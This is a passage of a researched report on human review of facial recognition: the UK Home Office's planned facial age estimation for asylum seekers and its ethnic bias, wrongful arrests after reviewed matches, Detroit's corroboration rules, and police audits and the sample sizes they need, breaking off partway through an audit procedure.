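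The number of children wrongly judged to be adults is more informative than the percentage. Biometric Update's *From phrenology to performance data, UK immigration age estimation debate intensifies* cites Home Office figures showing that officials made this mistake with 755 children in 2025. If the reassessments were right, the true number for the year is at least that high. That is enough to show that two officers judging by eye are not a reliable safeguard.

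To measure the error rate properly, the Home Office could send a random sample of the people judged to be adults for a full assessment, whether or not they asked for one. If social workers found that 60 out of 300 were children, the true rate would probably be between about 16% and 25%.

### The plan for a facial age estimate

The Home Office announced in July 2025 that it would explore facial age estimation, having dropped plans to use X-rays and scans. It expects to test the software in 2026 and introduce it at the border in 2027. Cognitec, which also supplies the search software for the UK's police database, will provide the algorithm as a subcontractor under a three-year contract worth £322,000, according to Biometric Update's *UK selects Cognitec for facial age estimation in asylum assessments*. Cognitec's age estimator has problems, but the differences between ethnic groups in the police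 software are not evidence about it, because age estimation is a separate technique.

Under the plan, officers would photograph a person whose age they doubt and see the software's estimate before deciding. They would not use the software if they were already satisfied that the person was a child. The guide describes the estimate as a way for officers to test their own judgement and says that an officer will always make the decision.

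The guide puts the error of even the best systems at about 2.5 years near the age of 18, but it gives no results from the Home Office's own tests. The department refused to release its internal evaluation when journalists requested it under freedom of information law, saying officials needed a "safe space" to debate the issue. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit investigative newsroom, obtained a leaked copy and described the refusal in *Asylum by Algorithm*.

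### What the leaked tests and the audit found

The leaked evaluation, dated April 2025, covered seven algorithms and 2.5 million images, most of them from visas and residence permits. Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology* focuses on the "best performing supplier" without naming it, so the results may not be Cognitec's. That supplier's software tended to overestimate children's ages, and its average estimate for 17-year-olds was over 18. Its average error for men and boys from sub-Saharan Africa was double that for other groups. For girls from the region, the average error was 4.6 years, and an overestimate of that size would make a 14-year-old look like an adult.

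People from sub-Saharan Africa were also the largest group to have their ages questioned in 2025. An average across all 2.5 million images therefore overstates how well the software would perform on the people it is meant for.

Only about 500 people in the evaluation had photographs taken when officials first encountered them, which is when officers would use the software. These photographs were "routinely worse" than later ones of the same people. The evaluation could not separate the effect of poor photographs from the effects of stress and ill health after a dangerous journey. Officers would face both problems, but the Home Office needs to know how much each contributes because a better camera could fix only the poor photographs.

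Lighthouse Reports also analysed the results of Cognitec's April 2026 entry in NIST's tests. NIST publishes the share of 16-year-olds whose estimated age is at or above each possible cut-off. The drop from one cut-off to the next gives the share at each estimated age. For example, if 70% are estimated to be 17 or over and 60% to be 18 or over, then 10% are estimated to be 17.

With a cut-off of 18, Cognitec's software classified more than two-thirds of 16-year-olds in border photographs as adults, and more than a third in the better photographs from immigration offices. Jha attributes the two-thirds figure to the leaked evaluation, but it comes from the NIST data. An unbiased algorithm with an average error of 2.5 years, the Home Office's general figure, would classify about a quarter of 16-year-olds as over 18, so that figure is a poor guide to how Cognitec's software performs with border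 photographs.

Across NIST's four sets of photographs, the software judged more than half of 16-year-olds from West Africa to be over 18, but less than a quarter of those from Eastern Europe. Less than 2% of the asylum seekers whose ages officials assessed in 2025 were European. The software did worse on boys than on girls in the border photographs but better in the office ones, so an officer could not correct for the bias with a simple rule based on sex.

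The guide suggests that a challenge age could reflect the "significantly over 18" test. Fewer children would be classified as adults and, as usual, more adults would be classified as children, but error rates would remain unequal. A 16-year-old from West Africa was more than twice as likely as one from Eastern Europe to be classified as an adult with a cut-off of 18, and more than ten times as likely with a cut-off of 24. As with the police software, the ratio can grow while the number of children harmed falls in both groups. A higher cut-off would therefore still help West African children, though less than it would help Eastern European children.

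Cognitec said it was not allowed to comment on the Home Office project. It did say that demographic differences affect every algorithm in NIST's age tests, that the causes are complex and often related to image quality, and that its own algorithm has low bias compared with others of similar accuracy. This may be true, but a buyer also needs to know whether a more accurate product exists and whether any product is accurate enough for this decision.

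The Home Office replied that the software would not overrule human judgement, that officers would treat people as children when their age was uncertain, and that it had commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to review the testing independently.

### Whether the estimate would correct officers or confirm their mistakes

The case for the software rests partly on officers' poor record of judging age. People misjudge ages from photographs by about eight years on average, and border officers work under pressure. A software estimate of 15 could make an officer reconsider before sending a child to adult accommodation. Border security minister Alex Norris stresses that the software could also expose adults who take support away from real children by falsely claiming to be children themselves.

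How much an age estimate should change an officer's mind depends on whether it puts the person over or under 18. Suppose officers are unsure about 100 people, half of them aged 16 and half aged 25. Assume that the software estimates two-thirds of the 16-year-olds to be over 18, as it did with the border photographs, and 99% of the 25-year-olds to be over 18.

| Software's estimate | Aged 16 | Aged 25 | Chance that the person is an adult |
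|---|---|---|---|
| 18 or over | 33.3 | 49.5 | 60% |
| Under 18 | 16.7 | 0.5 | 3% |

An estimate over 18 raises the chance that the person is an adult from 50% to only 60%, whereas an estimate under 18 is strong evidence that the person is a child. Real cases would be less clear, because many of the adults whose ages officers doubt are probably closer to 18 than to 25. But an estimate under 18 would still be stronger evidence than one over 18 as long as the software overestimates teenagers' ages. An officer who gives both estimates equal weight will make avoidable mistakes about children.

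The same figures give an estimate of how many of the officers' existing mistakes the software could correct. If officers wrongly judge 100 children aged 16 to be adults, and the software's mistakes are unrelated to theirs, the software would disagree with the officers about at most 33 of them. The real number would probably be lower, because the same things are likely to mislead both officers and software. Both tend to overestimate the ages of young people, and a face that looks older after months of hunger and stress could fool both. Better photographs or a higher cut-off would help the software catch more of these mistakes.

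Anna Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch argues that the promise of human judgement offers little reassurance because of automation bias. The face-matching experiments support her, although none tested immigration officers judging ages. The Home Office's policy may make the problem worse. Officers are allowed to judge someone an adult only if the evidence is very strong, and according to the guide, the estimate will give staff "greater confidence". An officer who would have given a 17-year-old the benefit of the doubt may not do so after seeing an estimate of 22.

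The estimate could also weaken the rule that two officers must decide independently. If both see the same estimate and follow it, the second officer adds almost no protection.

Jha objects to the software's accuracy and to its use in the initial decision. That decision determines which protections apply, and it comes before a social worker's assessment and usually before the young person has spoken to a lawyer. A tool that the Home Office calls "assistive" can therefore heavily influence the outcome before anyone hears the person's account. The British Association of Social Workers similarly says that the software may not distinguish a 16-year-old Syrian from an 18-year-old Syrian, but a social worker can ask about their lives.

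This is a good argument for spending more on full assessments, but it doesn't show that officers would do worse with the software than without it. They already make the first decision without a social worker's assessment, and they get hundreds of cases wrong each year. Evidence of how officers' decisions change when they see an estimate would settle the matter.

The government has made such evidence hard to examine. It disbanded its scientific advisory committee on age assessment shortly before announcing the plan. Tim Cole, a medical statistician who sat on the committee, suspects that ministers wanted to avoid its criticism. In a letter, Human Rights Watch and 62 other groups call for a halt to the plan, partly because of the lack of transparency (*UK*, 2026). Foxglove, a legal advocacy group, said on its campaign page *Email Shabana Mahmood* in October 2026 that the Home Secretary was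 still refusing to publish the official impact assessments.

The Home Office could test the software without putting any children at risk. For several months, officers would decide as they do now while the software recorded an age estimate that nobody at the border could see. Social workers would then assess a random sample of everyone judged to be an adult, and the Home Office would count how many of the officers' mistakes the estimate would have caught. A second stage could show officers the estimate after they had recorded their own decisions, to measure how often they changed their minds and in which direction.

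If the software is used at all, the safest rule would be to let a low estimate stop officers from treating someone as an adult without a social worker's assessment, and to ignore high estimates. EIN, an immigration law information service, quotes a weaker demand, that an estimate should never be the sole or decisive basis for judging a young person to be an adult. That would still let a high estimate tip a doubtful case. Ignoring high estimates would not help ministers catch adults who claim to be children, but given Cognitec's results on border photographs, a high estimate is poor evidence of adulthood anyway.

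## Wrongful arrests after a person had reviewed the match

Police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, Porcha Woodruff, Angela Lipps and Alvi Choudhury after a person had checked each facial recognition match. Police forces often answer concerns about the technology by pointing out that a person checks every match. Court papers, lawyers' statements and news reports show what the reviewers compared and what they could have checked instead.

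### Robert Williams and Porcha Woodruff in Detroit

In 2018, a thief stole watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. The police had a blurry still from the security video, according to *Williams v. City of Detroit* by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), whose lawyers represented Williams. The Michigan State Police ran a search, the software returned an old driving licence photo of Williams as a possible match, and an examiner passed on his name. Detroit police then showed a photo line-up to a security contractor, who picked Williams. She had watched the video but had never seen the thief in person.

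Police arrested him in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours. Before the arrest, nobody had asked where he was at the time of the theft. He had been driving home from work and had posted a video from his car. In the interview room, he held the still next to his face, and detectives could see that it showed someone else. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

Detroit had no policy on facial recognition at the time of the search that led to Williams. It later adopted one that required three independent sign-offs, according to a police statement in Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024). Three people approved the match to Porcha Woodruff in 2023, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), which ended her lawsuit against LaShauntia Oliver, the officer in charge of the case.

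A man had carjacked a driver at gunpoint, apparently with a woman's help. The next day, a woman who fitted her description returned the victim's phone to a petrol station, where a camera filmed her. Oliver requested a search using a low-quality still in which a hat hid the woman's forehead, eyebrows and hairline. The software returned 73 candidates, and an investigator chose Woodruff from among them. An analyst reviewed his choice and a manager confirmed it. The court found no evidence of how the investigator had chosen her.

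The victim then picked Woodruff from a line-up that included an eight-year-old mugshot of her. He had spent hours with the woman police were looking for, so he was a much better witness than the contractor in Williams's case, but he still identified the wrong person. A police captain, a prosecutor and a magistrate all approved the arrest warrant.

Oliver had other evidence to follow. Police had caught a man driving the stolen car, who said the woman in the picture was a Facebook friend called Trinidad. Woodruff's criminal record mentioned a tattoo on her upper right arm, but Oliver had seen no tattoo on the woman in the footage. Woodruff was also eight months pregnant, which her lawyers argued Oliver could have discovered by driving 15 minutes to her house.

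Oliver realised the mistake as soon as she saw Woodruff in custody. She said that she couldn't simply ignore a valid warrant, and she failed to reach the prosecutor that day. She told the magistrate that police had the wrong person, but the magistrate let the case continue. Woodruff left custody that evening and went to hospital with contractions. The court dismissed the charges on 7 March, 19 days after her arrest.

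### Angela Lipps in Fargo

In spring 2025, a woman used fake identity cards to withdraw money from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photograph from a fake card through Clearview AI, a commercial face search service. The search returned a social media photo of Angela Lipps, who lived about 1,200 miles away in Tennessee, as a possible match, according to Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*.

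In MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026), Dave Zibolski, then Fargo's police chief, admitted that his detectives had wrongly assumed West Fargo had also searched with the banks' surveillance pictures. He pointed out that someone who uses a fake card is not necessarily the person pictured on it. Even a perfect match would therefore have identified only the person pictured on the card, and comparing that face with Lipps's more carefully could not have fixed the problem.

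The officer in charge seems to have relied on the match and basic comparisons with Lipps's social media and driving licence photos, according to Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work*. PPC Land reports that a detective wrote in court documents that Lipps's facial features, body type and hairstyle appeared to match the suspect's. Lipps claims in her lawsuit that he ignored clear differences, including a tattoo on her neck that the woman in the footage didn't have. Nobody from the Fargo police contacted Lipps before her arrest.

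US marshals arrested Lipps in July 2025, and she spent more than five months in custody in the two states. Gulf News reports that part of her detention in Tennessee also involved unrelated probation violations. Her lawyer produced bank records that placed her in Tennessee at the time of the thefts, and prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 December. Investigators could have looked for those records before they sought a warrant.

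Lipps is suing Fargo and the detective for $10 million. In their reply, they deny breaking the law and say investigators used other methods alongside facial recognition. The city admits that its police had no written policy or in-house training on the technology, according to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*.

### Alvi Choudhury in England

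In January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his home in Southampton on suspicion of a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, about 100 miles away. Thames Valley Police had compared CCTV images of the burglar with the national custody database, and Cognitec's software had returned Choudhury as a possible match. His photograph was in the database only because police had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after someone assaulted him on a night out, according to Antena 3's *L-a confundat algoritmul*, which relays a Guardian investigation.

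Eastern Eye's *UK police wrongly arrest Asian man in Southampton after facial recognition error* reports that Choudhury says the burglar looked about ten years younger than him and had lighter skin, a bigger nose and no beard. Choudhury offered evidence that he had been at work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary, but police held him for nearly ten hours. Later inquiries ruled him out.

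Thames Valley Police apologised for the distress but maintained that the arrest was lawful. The force said it was based on officers' "own visual assessment" and that the technology "did not determine the arrest", according to Attack of the Fanboy's *AI facial recognition technology wrongly targets innocent citizen*. But the officers compared Choudhury with the burglar only because the software had suggested him.

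Better reviewers might have prevented this arrest. Mike Neville, a former Metropolitan Police detective who founded a unit of super-recognisers, told the New Statesman that Thames Valley Police has about 40 super-recognisers but consulted none of them. They might well have noticed the differences that Choudhury describes. If they had found the faces similar, though, the police would still have needed to check where Choudhury was on the day of the crime.

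### What would be left without the match

Eurasia Review suggests testing for corroboration by removing the software's suggestion from the file and asking what reliable evidence still connects the person to the crime. The table shows the results of this test for the four arrests.

| Suspect | Main evidence besides the match | What is left without the match |
|---|---|---|
| Williams | A contractor picked him from a line-up | Nothing |
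| Woodruff | The victim picked her from a line-up, and she had a criminal record | Only the record, which didn't link her to the carjacking |
| Lipps | A detective thought her photographs resembled the suspect | Nothing that Fargo has made public |
| Choudhury | Officers thought he resembled the burglar | Nothing that the police have made public |

In all four cases, police treated resemblance as separate evidence. A second look at the same faces can rule out a bad match, but a reviewer who agrees that two faces look alike has learned nothing about where the suspect was or what they did. Automation bias also makes the reviewer's agreement less reliable.

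Line-ups have the same problem, though less obviously. In an ordinary line-up, police have found the suspect in some other way, such as through a fingerprint, so there is no special reason for an innocent suspect to look more like the offender than the other people do. A facial recognition search removes this protection because any innocent person it selects was chosen for looking like the offender.

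As a hypothetical example, suppose a suspect is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60% of the time. If they pick an innocent suspect 5% of the time, being picked raises the chance of guilt from 50% to 92%. If the innocent suspect is a lookalike whom witnesses pick 40% of the time, being picked raises it to only 60%. The strength of a witness's confident choice as evidence can therefore vary widely between investigations.

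Corroboration has to come from evidence other than the face, such as phone location data, a fingerprint, a purchase or stolen goods. Police should also look for evidence that the person is innocent. Lipps's bank records and Choudhury's work meetings would have been far more useful to the police than another opinion on whether the faces matched.

### What US courts have decided

An officer may not be liable for an arrest made without corroboration, even if it was bad police work. Because Oliver had a valid warrant, Woodruff had to show that Oliver had knowingly or recklessly misled the people who approved it. The judge found that failing to mention the tattoo was at most negligent and ruled for Oliver in August 2025.

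The judge called the arrest troubling. She took seriously the ACLU's argument that a false match can taint a line-up, but didn't rule on it because Woodruff's side had chosen not to make it. Even if the argument had succeeded, Oliver would probably have had qualified immunity, which protects US officials from damages unless existing law gave them fair warning that their conduct was unconstitutional.

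Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud after a face recognition match. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he wasn't at the bank. In November 2026, a federal judge ruled that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" and refused to grant the detective immunity at this stage, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The case has not gone to trial, so Osorio still has to prove that the detective relied on the match alone.

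Osorio alleges in his complaint that Florence's policy already treated matches only as leads. If his account is right, the policy didn't stop the detective, so police forces also need a way to stop an arrest when no other evidence supports the match.

### Detroit's rules since 2024

Detroit agreed to such a system when it settled Williams's lawsuit in June 2024. It also paid him $300,000, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*. The rules are attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024). An investigation now has to go through these steps:

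1. A trained detective asks the Crime Intelligence Unit for a search. The crime must be a robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide or first-degree home invasion.
2. An examiner checks the request and rejects it if the image is unsuitable or there is no reasonable suspicion that the person in it was involved.
3. The examiner searches a database that includes mugshots. If a possible match emerges, a second examiner and a supervisor must also approve it.
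4. The detective receives a report that describes any weaknesses in the image and any edits to it. The report gives the date of the matching photograph and says how many other photographs of that person the database holds. It also warns that the match is only a lead.
5. The detective looks for independent, reliable evidence that this person committed the crime. Without it, police may not hold a line-up.
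6. Only someone who saw the offender in person may view a line-up. An officer who doesn't know which person is the suspect shows the photographs one at a time, and none of them may come from a facial recognition search.
7. Before making an arrest or requesting a warrant, the detective needs evidence beyond the match and the line-up, and written approval from two commanding officers. The search report must go with any warrant request.

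The fifth step would probably have made the most difference to Woodruff. The carjacking qualified for a search, and three people had approved the match, much as the third step requires. But police had no independent evidence against her, so the fifth step would have prevented them from showing her photograph to the victim. In Williams's case, the sixth step would have kept the contractor from viewing the line-up.

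The rules also make a poor match easier to notice. If the database holds five photographs of someone and the search returns only the oldest, the detective has a reason to doubt the result.

The court can enforce the agreement for four years, and during that time the police may not propose weaker rules. Officers who break the facial recognition policy can lose their jobs. These measures matter because Detroit had already tried relying on internal sign-offs.

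The weak point is the meaning of "independent reliable evidence". Detroit's form has boxes for DNA, fingerprints, phone records and witness statements, plus three marked "other". In 2023, then-police chief James White asked for evidence that a suspect had the "means, ability and opportunity" to commit the crime (Fortune, 2024). That standard might have protected Lipps and Choudhury, who lived far from the crimes. It would protect a local suspect much less, because thousands of innocent people in Detroit could have been near that petrol station.

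Maryland law has a similar gap. It requires "additional, independently obtained evidence" to support a match, and the ACLU of Maryland has asked the state police to make clear that a line-up held after a search does not count as such evidence.

### Nine searches in a year

Detroit police ran 136 facial recognition searches in 2021, 100 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. Only one of the nine searches in 2025 produced a lead.

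The fall could mean that the rules are working. Detectives may have stopped submitting images that were unlikely to produce a match and may now try other methods first. Victoria Camille, a member of the city's police oversight board, welcomed the low number and said the technology should be a "last resort".

The recent fall in searches could also mean that detectives have abandoned a useful tool because it involves too much paperwork or could get them fired. Nine searches a year is very few for a large city, and some violent crimes may have gone unsolved because nobody ran a search. The limit on types of crime can't explain the fall, since Detroit introduced it in 2019.

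The number of rejected requests would help decide between these explanations. If detectives made 100 requests and examiners rejected 91, the fall would mostly reflect screening, whereas if they made only ten, detectives have largely stopped asking. The single lead fits either explanation, because examiners may be rejecting weak candidate matches they would once have sent to detectives, or detectives may be saving searches for their hardest cases.

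Detroit could also run old images from solved cases through the current process and count how many offenders it would have found. Without such a test, the low number of searches shows that fewer people are at risk of a false match, but not how many offenders the city misses as a result.

### The police case for facial recognition

The police have evidence that facial recognition searches help them identify suspects. In the year to March 2025, London's Metropolitan Police received 17,760 images of unidentified suspects and identified 10,431 of them. Facial recognition software accounted for 2,126 of those identifications, or about 20%, according to figures that Neville obtained and shared with the New Statesman. He argues that the force should spend more on people, who made the other 80%. The software's contribution is still substantial unless many of its identifications were wrong or staff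 would have made them anyway, and the figures don't show whether either is true.

Police also cite live facial recognition, which helped the Metropolitan Police arrest more than 1,300 suspects between January 2024 and September 2025. These arrests are weak evidence for the kind of search that led police to Williams or Choudhury. Police already had grounds to seek the people arrested using live facial recognition before the alerts, and officers only needed to confirm that they had stopped the right person.

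A corroboration rule would still let the police use both methods. A detective with no suspect could start with a search and then investigate the person it suggests. The rule would prevent an arrest only when the police found nothing else against that person, which is when a mistake is most likely.

### What the known cases cannot show

In April 2026, the ACLU counted 14 people in the United States who were publicly known to have been wrongfully arrested after a false match, Eurasia Review reports. The fourteenth was Kimberlee Williams, whom Oklahoma police arrested in 2021 on a Maryland warrant. Her lawyers say she had never been to Maryland and spent six months in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges.

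Other counts differ. Tom's Hardware's *Tennessee grandmother wrongly jailed for six months, latest victim of AI-driven misidentification* called Lipps at least the ninth American victim. Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother* reported that by September, Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, which works on police accountability, had put the number at 16 or more.

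These are all minimum figures. Kimberlee Williams's case took about five years to enter the ACLU's count, and the ACLU's Nate Freed-Wessler says police sometimes deliberately avoid recording their use of AI. A suspect who never learns about the search can't challenge it. Others may plead guilty. Phil Mayor, one of Robert Williams's lawyers, says a match combined with a line-up result puts suspects under heavy pressure to do so. The people who clear their names are more likely to have a strong alibi and a good lawyer.

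The counts also can't be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how many arrests in the United States followed a facial recognition search. British police run about 25,000 searches of the national database a month, or 300,000 a year. One publicised case like Choudhury's is compatible with a wrongful arrest in every 10,000 searches, which would be 30 a year, or in every 100,000, which would be three.

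Cases in which review worked rarely become public. West Fargo police had the same match to Lipps and didn't seek charges, because they lacked enough evidence against anyone. Their decision is known only because Fargo police arrested her. If Fargo police had been equally careful, Lipps might never have learned that the software had suggested her, and the prevented arrest would not appear in any count.

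The Detroit settlement requires a more informative count. Auditors must use the police department's log of search requests to find every arrest or warrant that followed a lead between February 2017 and August 2023, and record whether independent evidence supported it. This could show how often police acted on a match without corroboration, including in cases where the suspect never sued.

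## Audits, inspections and staff surveys of human review

An auditor can examine cases that never led to a complaint or a lawsuit. A complete log is enough to check that a person reviewed each case, but it is harder to check whether the reviewer was right, because the auditor has to find out the true answer, often from evidence the reviewer never saw. Recent audits of police facial recognition in Britain and New York mostly checked whether reviews and other safeguards were in place, and poor records often made even that difficult.

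### The inspection of police searches in England and Wales

In November 2025, Home Secretary Shabana Mahmood asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine how police use facial recognition to search for people in recorded images. In March and April 2026, inspectors visited the National Crime Agency and seven police forces: British Transport Police, the Metropolitan Police, Cheshire, Dorset, Gwent, Northumbria and Surrey. They reported in November 2026.

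HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* calls the searches a valuable way to identify suspects but asks police to do more to prevent wrongful arrests. Experienced investigators generally understood that they had to corroborate a match. Less experienced investigators, who according to Biometric Update were more likely to request searches, often understood this less well.

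Some investigators acted on facial recognition matches without corroborating them. In a small number of cases, officers relied on the software so heavily that it "led to inappropriate investigative action", according to the inspectors' report, quoted in LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*. The inspectors visited seven forces, so their findings don't show how often this happens nationally.

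The inspectors could not tell for certain whether the search algorithm's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests. Poor records are a likely reason, since forces often lacked the information to evaluate what the searches had added to their investigations.

Police forces are also supposed to audit 1% of their own facial recognition records. The table shows what the 43 forces in England and Wales had done, according to National Police Chiefs' Council figures from the inspection report, as reported by LBC.

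| Result | Forces |
|---|---|
| Audited the required number of files | 2 |
| Audited more than the required 1% | 10 |
| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
| Had an auditor who could not access the database | 2 |
| Sent no return or incomplete information | 22 |

Only 12 forces are known to have met the requirement. Some of the 22 with missing or incomplete returns may have too, so the true number is between 12 and 34. In nine forces, nobody was able to do the audit.

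Even perfect returns would show only that auditors had opened enough files. To learn whether operators chose the right faces, the council would also need to know how many mistakes the auditors found and how they determined which face was correct.

The inspectorate made 16 recommendations, with deadlines in June and December 2027. It said that by the end of June, every force should have a policy on these searches, and officials should review the audit requirements and assess data protection risks more often. The College of Policing should review training for database users and add guidance to the national programmes for investigators. The police chiefs should set rules on informing the public, and the Home Office should consider new legislation and a statutory code of practice.

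By December, police should be collecting data on the results of searches, the government should have set up independent oversight, and the new national search system should be running, with mandatory training. Chief Constable Amanda Blakeman, the police chiefs' lead on the database, said work was already under way in the areas the recommendations cover.

The review of audit requirements is an opportunity to start measuring operators' mistakes. If the review changes only how many files forces must open, operators' accuracy will remain unknown even if compliance improves.

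### What database users know about the rules

The Home Office published a survey of 779 Police National Database users at the same time as the inspection. A facial recognition match does not meet the legal requirements for identification evidence, but about a third of respondents thought it did or were unsure. Nearly two-thirds could not recall any training on facial recognition in the past year.

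The 779 respondents were 13% of those eligible, so about 5,200 people did not answer. Roughly 260 respondents got the evidence question wrong or were unsure. Among everyone eligible, that share could range from about 4%, if all the non-respondents knew the rule, to about 91%, if none did. Neither extreme is plausible, but the usual margin of error for a survey of this size, about three percentage points either way, covers only chance and not differences between the people who answered and those who didn't.

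The bias could go in either direction. Users interested in facial recognition may be more likely to respond, and they probably know the rules better than their colleagues. Users annoyed about poor training may also be more likely to respond, which would make training look rarer than it is. Some respondents may have had training and forgotten it.

A smaller survey with a higher response rate would be more reliable. The Home Office could choose 300 users at random and remind them until 270 had answered. The 30 missing answers could then change the result by at most ten percentage points.

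The survey respondents were also people who use the database themselves, and detectives who only receive a match from an operator may know less about it. Even an investigator who knows that a match isn't evidence may skip the further checks when short of time.

### Missing reviews in New York

New York police policy requires a peer review and a supervisor's approval before an examiner sends a possible match to an investigator. In November 2026, the city's inspector general for the police reported on whether the department followed this policy. Biometric Update's *NYPD facial recognition oversight gaps exposed after 26,000 searches* describes the findings, which led to 17 recommendations.

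The Intelligence Division marked about 33% of its recorded searches in 2024 and 2025 as having no supervisory review. The figure covers only that division, and some of the unreviewed searches may have produced no match for a supervisor to approve, so it doesn't measure the share of the department's matches that went unchecked. A different unit, the Facial Identification Section, carried out about 26,000 analyses in 2025. The written requirements were also ambiguous. The inspector general recommended that supervisors consistently approve potential matches.

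The other two-thirds of searches may not all have had a proper review either, because a log entry can't show whether a supervisor compared the photographs or just ticked a box. Units also failed to document peer reviews, so an auditor can't tell whether a colleague checked a match without recording it or never checked it.

Records of requests for outside searches had a similar gap. Between October 2023 and October 2025, the department approved 98 requests for searches of other image collections and referred them to US Customs and Border Protection. The records contained no refusals and little explanation of the approvals. Without written reasons, an auditor cannot tell whether every request was justified or approval was a formality.

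If an examiner alters a face image and nobody keeps the original, a second examiner cannot fairly repeat the comparison, and an auditor may be unable to check the match. The department's software includes a paintbrush and other tools that its policy does not permit, and officials acknowledged that some former investigators had edited images extensively.

New York's Local Law 55 of 2025 requires the police department to record changes to images, keep both the original and changed versions, and undergo annual audits of its facial recognition. The department had rejected similar recommendations in 2022. It has since moved the Intelligence Division's requests into a central case management system, which should make missing reviews easier to find.

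### The data regulator's police audits

The ICO has audited the use of facial recognition by police in South Wales and Gwent, Essex, Leicestershire, West Yorkshire and Greater Manchester. Its auditors read policies, interviewed staff, inspected records and watched demonstrations of the technology, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations*. They made 107 recommendations, of which the forces accepted 93 in full and 14 in part.

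In August 2026, the ICO's *Facial recognition in policing* described the results of these five audits as mixed. Forces had generally documented a legal basis for using the technology but still needed to make significant improvements. Greater Manchester Police received only "limited" assurance for searches of recorded images because it had no policy on using the national database and had not defined who was responsible for what.

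The ICO's audit of the Metropolitan Police followed in November. Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition* reports 18 recommendations on searches of recorded images, three of them urgent, and 11 on live facial recognition. The force's data protection officer appeared "detached" from the oversight of searches, and the ICO could not confirm that investigators followed the rules on how long to keep the images they searched with. The force also did not officially record completion rates for its live facial recognition training.

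The Metropolitan Police still received a "reasonable" rating for both uses. The rating means the force had procedures to support compliance with data protection law, and a force could earn it without testing how often its operators pick the wrong face.

The published summaries also leave out a lot. Computer Weekly noted that the one for South Wales and Gwent gave each recommendation's priority but not its content. The police welcomed the audit as independent assurance and added that the technology had never led to a wrongful arrest in South Wales. An audit of data protection procedures can't confirm that claim, though it may be true.

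In March, the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) called on all police forces to test routinely for bias and discriminatory outcomes. The ICO's recommendations from the five audits include logging every use of the technology, setting standards for image quality and developing internal audits. Good logs would give later auditors the cases they need to test the reviewers' accuracy.

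### How many cases to check

An audit may find no mistakes because it checked too few cases. If reviewers are wrong 1% of the time and an auditor checks 300 cases at random, the chance that the sample contains no mistakes is:

0.99^300 ≈ 4.9%

About one such audit in 20 would therefore find nothing wrong. The table shows how this chance depends on the error rate and the sample size.

| True error rate | No mistakes in 10 cases | No mistakes in 300 cases | No mistakes in 3,000 cases |
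|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 74% | 5% |
| 1% | 90% | 5% | almost 0% |
| 5% | 60% | almost 0% | almost 0% |

As a rule of thumb, if an audit of n cases finds no mistakes, the true error rate is unlikely to be above 3/n. For 300 cases, that is 1%. An organisation that wants to show its error rate is below 0.1% needs to audit about 3,000 cases without finding a mistake.

The requirement to audit 1% of police records gives small forces very small samples. Two forces made more than 25,000 search requests in the year to March 2026, while several made fewer than 1,000. If each request creates one record, a force with 25,000 requests has to audit 250 records, and a force with 1,000 has to audit only ten. An audit of ten records would probably find no mistakes even if one decision in 20 was wrong, so small forces need a minimum number of records to audit as well as a percentage.

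The calculation also assumes that auditors recognise every mistake. If they notice only half, an error rate of 1% looks like 0.5%, and 22% of the time they will find no mistakes in a sample of 300.

### Which cases to check

A random sample of all applicants would consist mostly of easy cases. In the earlier example of a million applicants, the software and reviewers together made 825 mistakes, so a random sample of 300 applicants would have a 78% chance of containing no mistakes. An auditor would learn more by taking 300 cases from each kind of decision.

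| Decision | Cases | Wrong decisions | Share wrong | Mistakes expected in a sample of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software passed the applicant | 989,110 | 100 | 0.01% | 0.03 |
| Reviewer passed the applicant | 9,517 | 126 | 1.3% | 4 |
| Reviewer rejected the applicant | 1,373 | 599 | 44% | 131 |

An auditor who looked only at rejections would conclude that the reviewers were far too strict, and would miss all 226 impostors who were accepted. An auditor who relied on complaints would get much the same impression. Reviewers would also learn that passing a doubtful applicant was safer for them than rejecting one.

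The sample of the software's passes would almost certainly contain no impostors. To find some, the auditor could check a larger share of the applicants who scored just above the threshold, then weight each mistake to correct for the uneven sampling. If the auditor checks one in ten applicants near the threshold and one in 1,000 elsewhere, a mistake found near the threshold represents about ten mistakes, and one found elsewhere represents about 1,000.

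In a police search, an operator's decision that nobody on the candidate list matches is equivalent to a rejection. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* counted 81 positive matches from 4,006 searches (2%) of the Police National Database and a database of child abuse images. In the other 3,925 searches, operators may have overlooked some suspects, while other people may never have been in either database. An audit of only the 81 matches could find people whom operators wrongly put forward, but not those they missed.

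### A full audit, step by step

A full audit of the identity service in the example could work like this:

1. The service logs every review, including the software's score, the evidence the reviewer saw, her decision and reasons, and how long she took.
2. The auditor plants cases with known answers in the ordinary queue. Some are impostors who resemble the document holder, and others are genuine applicants with old or poor photographs. The reviewers don't know which cases are tests.
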